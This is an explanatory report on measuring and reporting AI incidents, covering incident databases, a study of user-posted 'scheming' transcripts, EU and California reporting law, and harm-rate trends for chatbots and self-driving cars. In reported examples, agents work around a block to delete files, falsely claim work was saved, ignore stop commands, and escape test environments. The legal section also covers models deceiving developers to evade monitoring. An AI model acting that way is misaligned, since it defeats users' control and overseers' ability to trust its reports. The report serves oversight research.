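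The main estimate also shows how much the databases miss. Mengesha and colleagues calculated, mostly from OpenAI's published figures, that about 4 million US conversations in 2025 met their definition. That number rests on several rough assumptions, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the databases would contain almost none of these conversations. A bad reply usually becomes news only if someone is seriously hurt and a relative finds the conversation. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data instead of the databases for harms this common and private.

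### Estimating how many incidents nobody recorded

When two lists cover the same kind of incident, their overlap can help estimate how many incidents are missing from both. This method is called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing the fish they catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one database lists 60 incidents, another lists 80, and 20 appear in both. The first database therefore contains 20 of the second one's 80 incidents, or a quarter. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first database has probably found about a quarter of those too. Since it has 60, the total should be about four times as many:

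N = (60 × 80) / 20 = 240

The two lists contain 120 different incidents between them, out of an estimated total of about 240, so about 120 are missing from both. Because only 20 incidents appear on both lists, chance alone makes the total uncertain, and its 95% range would run from roughly 170 to 300.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases don't meet this condition because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, they probably draw on many of the same news sources. If there were 400 incidents, independent lists of 60 and 80 would share about 12. If widely published news stories raised the overlap to 20, the formula would give an estimate of 240 incidents instead of 400.

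Incidents that never become news are a bigger problem. They can't appear on either list, so the estimate would be the same no matter how many there were. It is better understood as a low estimate of the number of newsworthy incidents.

Poor matching can instead make the estimate too high. If an analyst misses 5 of the 20 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the estimate rises to 320. The analyst also has to remove duplicates first, which would take a lot of work with the OECD's entries. The method would be more useful if the second list came from somewhere other than the news, such as court records, insurance claims or users' own accounts.

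### Collecting transcripts that users post

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, looked for cases in which users had posted evidence of an AI system "scheming", which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026, *Scheming in the wild*). It also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which might involve only disobedience or only concealment.

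The researchers collected posts on X from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the rest, including the screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. They kept posts that scored at least 5 and combined those about the same event.

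| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Possible reports | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Distinct incidents | 698 |

In one incident, an agent that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them. In another, a coding agent twice assured a user that it had saved some work when it hadn't, and the work was lost. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, which is widely used software, rejected an agent's proposed code, and the agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him.

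Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Possible reports rose by a factor of only 1.7, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction by only 1.3, so more people complaining about AI can't easily explain the whole increase. Using the same scoring model throughout also avoids distortion from a changing classifier.

But there are other explanations besides a greater tendency to scheme. Several popular agents came out during those five months, including OpenClaw in November, so people were probably giving AI systems more chances to misbehave. Users may also have become better at posting convincing evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate these causes. They also note that X has an unusually high share of technology professionals, and that confidentiality rules prevent many workers from posting their transcripts.

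The total depends heavily on the score threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. A threshold of 6 would have left 182. The scores seem reasonably consistent. On a test set of 52 posts, two human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70, and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This agreement doesn't show whether a screenshot is genuine, since a good forgery could fool both the experts and the model.

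Satyen K. Bordoloi, writing for the technology site Sify, objects that the study's language is "doing the heavy lifting instead of its data". This is a fair criticism of the word "scheming". Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that scheming is difficult to establish conclusively in any single case, and that the most harmful incidents may have happened because a model misunderstood its instructions. The criticism is weaker when the incidents are treated as records of harm, because losing a database harms a company regardless of the agent's reasons.

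METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is stricter and much smaller, with 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected. One incident in both collections involved an OpenClaw agent that began clearing out a user's emails and ignored her commands to stop. It happened in February 2026, but the database didn't add it until May at the earliest, whereas posts on X can reveal such an event within minutes.

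The project has continued as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's number, and more than 1,600 so far that year. The study had already counted 319 in the month to March 12, so if the method stayed the same, the monthly count must have fallen by about half before rising again in July. The OECD's monitor also picked up the July news, but it covers all 300 or so incidents in a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

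## What must be reported by law, and who outside the company can see the records?

News stories and users' posts depend on someone noticing a harm and choosing to talk about it. A law can require the company that holds the logs to keep them, study them and report what it finds. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the broadest such duties. The leading US example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which covers only the few companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") models.

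Most of the EU duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for hiring, education, policing, migration control and access to essential services, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". For example, a hospital that buys a program for ranking emergency patients is a deployer. The airline's booking agent in the earlier examples isn't high-risk, so these duties would not cover it.

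### Logs and monitoring under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. The article specifies fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that searches for faces in a crowd. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

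Those fields would help someone investigate a wrongful arrest. But the minimum doesn't include inputs that produced no match, so an investigator couldn't use it to find out how often the software failed to recognise someone in the database. For other high-risk systems, providers have more freedom to decide which events are relevant.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Six months could be too short for a case like Anthropic's January incident, which the company found in August. These rules would not have covered that incident, though, because it happened during a test.

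Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on their high-risk systems after sale, following a written plan. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. One provider of hiring software could count complaints while another checked a random sample of decisions, and both might comply even though nobody could compare their results. The Commission originally had the power to impose a standard template for the plans, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced this with a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027.

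### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

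A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It has at most 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. The 2-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", a breach of the law that affects people in several countries. If the provider doesn't yet have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

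The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Without this rule, a provider could patch its model immediately and make the failure impossible to reproduce.

These time limits start when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, so they don't limit how long detection takes. A company that took seven months to discover a serious injury could still meet the deadline by reporting it within the next 15 days.

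If another EU law already requires equivalent reports, or the system is a medical device, the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. An injury caused by an AI-controlled insulin pump, for example, would be reported to the medical device authorities under their own rules. Companies therefore don't have to report the same injury twice, but anyone counting injuries from AI would need both sets of records. If the same company or group developed both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, reports usually go to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

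The Act sets separate rules for providers of the largest general-purpose models, because a model such as the one behind a chatbot may have no single intended use. It places additional requirements on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning that the models' capabilities or reach could cause harm across the EU. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, these providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

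A voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they comply, sets more precise deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign it agree to report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. They also agree to monitor the news, research papers and incident databases, and to give users a way to report problems. A developer could then match a press story with its own transcripts, which the editors of incident databases never see.

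### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The July 2026 amendments postponed much of this, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Starting date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs and six months' retention (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Not yet in force |
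| Monitoring and serious-incident reports for high-risk systems (Articles 72 and 73) | August 2, 2026 | Formally in force, but with little or nothing to apply to |
| Incident reports for the largest general-purpose models (Article 55) | August 2, 2025 | In force, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the EU AI Act's monitoring and incident-reporting rules (Articles 72 and 73) took effect. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules begin to apply, unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. The provider of a high-risk system on sale today therefore appears to have no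 duty to report incidents.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* fits this reading, since it lists general-purpose models, prohibited uses, transparency and AI literacy as the areas of enforcement since August and puts the high-risk rules in 2027 and 2028. The Commission's final guidance on Article 73, due in August 2025, might settle the point, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that it was still unpublished. By then, only a limited number of member states had told the Commission which national body would be their main contact point.

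The exemption for older systems covers new copies of an old product as long as the design stays the same, so a hiring program first sold to private companies in 2026 could still be on sale in 2031 without its provider ever having to report an incident. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. As companies replace exempt products with newer ones, the number of reports will tend to rise even if the newer products are no more dangerous.

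General-purpose models have a shorter grace period. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
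2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. People lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Under SB 53, a risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth kind of event can require a report when nobody has been harmed.

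The developer has 15 days to report the incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses California's definition but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version was tied to harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Because the definitions now match, the two states' records can be compared, although the same incident may appear in both.

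SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026). In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found a duty to report AI incidents only in the EU, California and New York, so any such duty in Illinois is newer.

### A near miss under both laws

Suppose a frontier model that controls the chlorine at a town's water plant raises the dose to ten times the safe level. An operator notices the reading and closes a valve before any of the water leaves the plant. Assume the EU's high-risk rules are already in force and cover this system.

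The provider would not have to report this under Article 73. Nobody was hurt, and the plant kept running. Even a one-day closure might not count, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. California wouldn't require a report either, because nobody interfered with the model's weights, the error caused no harm and the model didn't deceive its developer.

| Change to the story | European Union | California |
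|---|---|---|
| The water reaches homes and makes several people seriously ill | Report within 15 days | Report if this counts as a loss of control, which is debatable |
| The water reaches homes and one person dies | Report within 10 days | The same question arises |
| The operator stops the water in time, but the model had sent false readings to its developer's monitor | No report | Report if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

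Based on the published facts, the unauthorised access that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026 probably doesn't fit any of SB 53's four categories. It happened during tests, and Anthropic reported no injuries and no attempt by a model to deceive the company in order to defeat its monitoring.

California's government seems to have recognised the gap. It recommended wider incident reporting after what it called "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, November 18, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law.

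### What becomes public

The public will see little of what companies report. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no mandate to combine them or share them publicly. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident they learn about, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission should receive most of the reports made under the Act. However, no rule requires it to turn them into a single data series.

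The AI Office must publish its decision when it finds that a company broke the rules or when it makes a company's commitments binding. The decision names the company and gives the main findings. So the public will learn about some enforcement cases, but perhaps not about similar incidents that led to no decision.

California and New York don't require companies to make their incident reports public. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The summary may show no incidents for several years, because the law covers few companies and sets a high threshold for reporting. Readers won't be able to tell whether an incident in California's summary also appears in a European record, so adding the totals could count the same incident twice.

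Officials can sometimes see far more than a company puts in its report. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office can order the providers it supervises to explain their systems and give access to them. It can also inspect premises, copy records, appoint outside experts and order a company to preserve its data. A company that refuses to supply information after a formal decision risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

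These powers would let an investigator ask for a tool call or system prompt that the original report left out. They don't help if the company has already deleted the log, and someone at the AI Office first needs a reason to ask.

### The dispute over near misses

Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase argued for broader reporting in a 2025 proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Sidhu and colleagues report that the proposal counts near misses as incidents. It also sets out standard details for each report, including the type of event, the severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the context.

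Near misses can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73, but a definition that requires harm serves this aim poorly. In the water-plant example, the first report would arrive only after people had become ill.

Near misses also provide more data. Suppose an authority receives 4 reports of serious harm in one year and 8 in the next. Even if the true average stayed at 4, the authority would receive 8 or more reports in about one year in twenty. If near-miss reports rose from 400 to 800, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Greater willingness to report could still explain the rise. The extra data would also help predict serious harm only if near misses and serious incidents had similar causes.

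The objection is that writing and reading all these reports takes work. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months, a rate of roughly 2,400 a year. If OpenAI sent every alert to an authority, and each took an official a day to assess, the authority would need about 11 full-time staff for OpenAI's internal agents alone. A sensible rule would exclude the many alerts that came from deliberate testing, but it would also have to cover customers' use, which is much larger.

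The reporting burden depends on which near misses the law covers. The AI Incident Database usually excludes cases in which a system's own safeguard worked as designed. A law could do the same and require a report only when luck or human intervention prevented serious harm. A company would then have to report the chlorine error, but not a filter blocking a dangerous request. Sidhu and colleagues raise the harder question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If the same fault affected 300 water plants, one report listing them all would be easier to assess than 300 separate reports.

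Wider reporting duties could discourage companies from searching their transcripts, since companies have to report only what they know about. So a duty to report near misses would work better alongside a duty to search for them.

Dixon and Frase's earlier paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Under such a scheme, companies could be required to report serious harm, while employees and users could report near misses to a confidential service. Aviation already has a similar arrangement.

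### Aviation's confidential reporting system

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

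The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a programme in 1975 to collect such warnings. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they add a report to a public database.

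The FAA agrees not to use these reports to punish the people who wrote them, unless they involve accidents or crimes. It can still act if it learns of a violation in another way. But a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days will usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, so many people in aviation evidently trust the system. Denmark provides a more direct comparison, because in 2001 it made aviation staff's reports confidential and protected the people who wrote them from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to more than 900 in its first year. Incidents did not increase sixtyfold in a year, so nearly all of the rise must have come from controllers being more likely to report them. Protection from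 punishment can't explain the whole increase, because the law also penalised staff who failed to report.

AI companies don't have this kind of protection in the EU. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A provider might still expect an investigation, a fine or a lawsuit.

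Copying aviation's rules may also not produce the same result. A pilot usually knows when a plane has come too close to the ground, and has a strong personal interest in preventing a repeat. Nobody was watching when Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police. Many AI incidents will have no human witness who could write to a confidential service, so finding them requires searching the logs.

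A pilot who avoids a suspension by reporting an incident still has good reason to fly safely, but a company that could avoid penalties by reporting its failures might find it cheaper to keep reporting them than to fix them. Protecting individual employees would be closer to the aviation model, because an engineer may know about a near miss that managers would prefer not to disclose.

Removing names from reports would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because there are thousands of pilots but only a few companies that train frontier models. A report about a model with a distinctive tool or an unusual failure could identify the developer even with the name removed.

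NASA's system is meant to supplement compulsory accident investigations, in which officials can examine flight recorders and wreckage. The EU has only begun to build a compulsory equivalent for AI, and most of the world has none.

### Voluntary disclosure

Companies can publish more than the law requires, and several did in 2026. The main advantage is that other developers can learn from it. OpenAI's account of its Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to start searching its own transcripts two days later. If OpenAI had sent only a confidential report to California, Anthropic might have started months later.

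Voluntary accounts can also adapt to new kinds of failure faster than a legal definition can. Anthropic described models that worked around restrictions on real websites, including by using a link-shortening service to get around a limit on a web tool, which few legislators would have anticipated. It also published incidents that caused little harm and would have stayed inside the company under a narrow reporting law.

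Voluntary reporting is weak because a company controls what it looks for and what it discloses. Suppose one developer searches 100 million transcripts and publishes four incidents, while another searches none and publishes nothing. The second will look safer in a public database and may win customers from the first. If enough customers and journalists conclude that the second is safer, the first will have a reason to stop searching.

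A company also writes the first explanation of its own failure. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its revised explanation in September, but readers without the transcripts could not have corrected the first one themselves.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Outside assessors can reduce this dependence if they can see the records and publish what they find. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to bank examiners who work full-time inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

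OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four "embedded" assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, although the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
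|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | No company veto | Independent publication |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's arrangement goes further than the one for METR's October review of its risk report, which Anthropic had the right to veto. Someone with broad access can also ask why one test environment is missing from a search, unlike a reviewer who receives a fixed set of files.

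METR now works inside both companies, so it may be able to apply the same definition of an incident to both sets of records. A regulator that saw only the companies' separate reports would find that difficult. But a mistake in METR's methods could also affect what the public learns about two of the leading developers at once.

Six people can read only a tiny fraction of a large company's transcripts, so they will depend on automated searches, perhaps including the company's own. They should test those searches with planted cases. Redactions can also change the meaning of a result. If the company removes the number of runs from a report but leaves the number of incidents, readers can't calculate a rate. Assessors could help by marking each redaction and stating whether the missing text would change their conclusions.

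These arrangements are agreements between a company and assessors it has accepted, and a developer can decline to sign one. They don't give assessors the powers of a regulator such as a bank examiner, who can examine a bank without its permission.

California may move closer to the banking model. The state recently passed SB 813, which creates a framework for organisations that independently assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets independence standards for AI auditors and creates a public registry of them. The November recommendations would go further by requiring independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopts them, outside access will no longer depend on a developer's consent.

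## Does a rising number of incidents mean that AI is becoming more dangerous?

Recorded AI incidents are rising quickly. Stanford University's AI Index has 149 for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI. The paper treats the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make sure it is safe. That may be true, but the counts can't establish it, because they depend on three things:

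recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

The table starts with a million runs of an agent and shows four ways in which 10 recorded incidents could become 20.

| | Runs | Harm rate | Reporting probability | Harmful events | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Use doubles | 2 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
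| Harm rate doubles | 1 million | 2 in 10,000 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Reporting doubles | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Use quadruples and harm rate halves | 4 million | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 200 | 20 |

In the last row, whether AI has become more dangerous depends on who is asking. A hospital that treats the victims has twice as many patients, but someone deciding whether to use the agent faces half the risk.

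Because the three factors multiply, an analyst who knows how much one has changed can divide it out. The AI Index's count grew by a factor of 1.55 from 2024 to 2025. Estimates by Mengesha and colleagues imply that US chatbot use roughly tripled between those years. If every incident involved a chatbot, and use grew as fast elsewhere, the product of the other two factors must have fallen by about half. The count wouldn't show whether chatbots had become safer or people had reported less of the harm. But many incidents involve cars, cameras or deepfakes, whose use grew at different rates, so it makes more sense to examine one kind of harm at a time.

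### Estimating exposure

A company can count its own runs, but outsiders usually need a proxy, a figure they expect to rise and fall with exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's records of miles driven by self-driving cars. For deepfakes, it uses the number of stars, or user bookmarks, that major open-source deepfake tools have on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Older stars gradually count for less.

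GitHub stars are a much less direct measure of exposure than miles driven, because one person may star a program and never run it, while another makes thousands of fake videos. Stars could still follow the trend in exposure if the number of videos per star stayed about the same. But a popular phone app would raise that number, because its users could make deepfakes without visiting GitHub. Harm per star would then rise even if the average deepfake was no more harmful.

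The same paper corrects for late reports. It estimates from past entries how long incidents take to reach the record, then scales up the recent counts. For example, if 40% of incidents usually appear within three months, 20 recorded incidents from the latest quarter suggest a true total of about 50. The correction will be inaccurate if editors become faster or slower at adding incidents.

### From a question to a trajectory

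Mengesha and colleagues combine these ideas in a method for comparing two periods. It starts with a question of the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?", where S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to count, and T is the period. For the airline's agent, the question could be "Among flight bookings that customers ask the agent to make, how many are for the wrong date per month?"

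An analyst who puts the question in this form has to choose a denominator before looking for numbers. If the question began "among customers", a business traveller with 30 bookings would count once, and the harm rate would be higher than the rate per booking.

The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in each period, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
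| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Census figures and a survey, to estimate how many people receive scam calls with cloned voices |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | No public data supports even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Abstain | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree |

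A result is only as reliable as the weakest estimate behind it, so an exact count of crashes can't make up for a guess about miles driven. Incident databases provide a minimum for harm, since at least as many events happened as they correctly record. For most questions, this minimum is too low to affect the answer.

Finally, the analyst compares the growth of harm with the growth of exposure. If harm has grown more slowly, the harm rate has fallen.

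| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely | Escalating: urgent attention |
| Exposure falling | Receding: continue the current strategy | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

If the evidence can't settle the question either way, the question is unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues count this as a finding because it identifies data that someone should collect.

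The labels describe only the direction of change, not its size. If use grew tenfold and the harm rate halved, five times as many people would be harmed, but the trajectory would still be labelled "mitigating". The method is also inconsistent about steady harm rates. When exposure is rising, its written definitions class a steady harm rate as "mitigating", but its simulation treats it as unclassifiable. An analyst who knows that a rate is steady could therefore get the same label as one who knows nothing about it. A separate label for steady rates would fix this.

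### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example produced an estimate that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million US conversations in 2025.

No public source gives the number of conversations in which US users seek support about such thoughts, so Mengesha and colleagues build it from several. In January 2024, ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users, of whom about 18% were in the US. ChatGPT received roughly 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. The number of US chatbot users was therefore about:

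140 million × 0.18 / 0.75 = 34 million

OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 34 million US users, that rate gives about 50,000 conversations a week. By December 2025, the estimated number of US users had grown to 243 million, and the same rate gives about 365,000 a week. The weekly figures add up to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

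To estimate harm, they multiply the number of these conversations by the share of "undesired" responses, which they derive from OpenAI's test results. They set this share at 60% through July 2025, 20% for August and September (after OpenAI released GPT-5), and 8% from October (after an update to that model).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
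| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Total harm grew by two-thirds while the harm rate fell by 44%, so the trajectory is "mitigating". (The published version prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but the conclusion is the right way round.)

Comparing whole years hides a turning point. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 undesired conversations a week in January 2024. If the number of users grew steadily, there were roughly 145,000 a week in July 2025. By December 2025 there were 29,000, slightly fewer than in January 2024, although there were seven times as many users. Someone who knew only that the yearly total rose from 2.4 million to 4 million would expect it to be still rising at the end of 2025. Monthly figures would have shown the change, but Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that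 their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

### How the simulation handles uncertainty

All four of these numbers are rough, so Mengesha and colleagues use a simulation to test whether errors could reverse the conclusion. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The simulation draws a random value for each of the four quantities from a log-normal distribution, which treats an estimate as equally likely to be double the true value or half of it. It then works out the trajectory and repeats the process many times. If exposure or the harm rate changes by less than about 5% in a draw, that draw counts as unclassifiable.

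For the self-harm case they chose a factor of 2 for both harm estimates and 1.5 for both exposure estimates. With those inputs, their formula puts about 82% of draws under "mitigating" and 14% under "escalating", with the remaining 4% too flat to classify. The published weights are more cautious:

| Trajectory | Share of draws (approximate) | Published weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigating | 82% | 58.6% |
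| Escalating | 14% | 9.8% |
| Unclassifiable | 4% | 31.6% |

The difference comes from a deliberate discount. When the draws disagree about the direction of the harm rate, the method subtracts the smaller share from the larger, here 82% minus 14%. It divides the resulting 68% between the two trajectories in their original proportions and counts the rest as unclassifiable. The 58.6% is therefore a discounted figure, and the chance that the harm rate fell would be about 84% on these inputs.

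Even the 84% depends on uncertainty factors chosen by judgement. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although harm was calculated by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses. If the number of users is 30% too high, both figures are 30% too high and the harm rate doesn't change. Treating this shared error as independent makes the verdict look less certain than it should. But a large error in the share of undesired responses could matter much more than the simulation allows for.

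### Testing the assumptions

The fall in the harm rate depends almost entirely on that share. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source of the figures, warns that the error rates don't represent average use, because OpenAI selected test conversations that were likely to provoke bad responses. A response also counts as undesired if it doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, even if it didn't encourage suicide. The 4 million is therefore probably much too high as an estimate of dangerous conversations, and it doesn't measure injuries.

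This problem affects the trend less. If the true shares in ordinary conversations were a tenth as high in both years, the total for 2025 would be 400,000 instead of 4 million, but the harm rate would still have fallen by 44%.

Another result from the same source suggests a smaller fall. Clinicians who rated responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the earlier GPT-4o. Starting from 60%, that reduction would leave about 29% rather than 8%. The harm rate for 2025 would then be between 0.43 and 0.49, depending on how well the first version of GPT-5 did. That is 19% to 29% lower than 0.60, rather than 44% lower.

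The calculation also applies OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. If other companies handled 40% of the conversations in 2025 and hadn't improved at all since 2024, the overall harm rate would be:

0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.44

The overall rate fell unless the other chatbots went from 60% undesired responses to 100%, which is hard to believe. So this assumption affects the size of the improvement more than its direction, at least for the average user.

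The national average could still hide a worsening problem for some users. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the widely reported suicides linked to chatbots involve teenagers, who are also drawn to services where a chatbot plays a character. These services are much smaller than ChatGPT, and their characters tend to agree with users and validate them. The largest, Character AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. If its responses to distressed teenagers had worsened, the national average would barely have moved, and we could detect the change only by asking about teenagers separately.

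The calculation uses 0.15% for both years, but nobody published a figure for 2024. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025 as an initial analysis and warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the result. If the true share in 2024 was 0.25%, there were about 6.7 million relevant conversations and 4 million undesired responses that year, the same number of undesired responses as in 2025. The harm rate would still have fallen from 0.60 to 0.33, but total harm wouldn't have grown. The evidence that chatbots responded better is therefore stronger than the evidence that total harm increased.

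### Self-driving cars

Estimates for self-driving cars need far fewer assumptions, because US law requires companies to report crashes. Since 2021, the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has collected reports of crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. Mengesha and colleagues use these reports as Tier 1 evidence.

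| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 |

In the first row, the crash rate fell by about 42% even though the number of crashes nearly doubled, and the simulation gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

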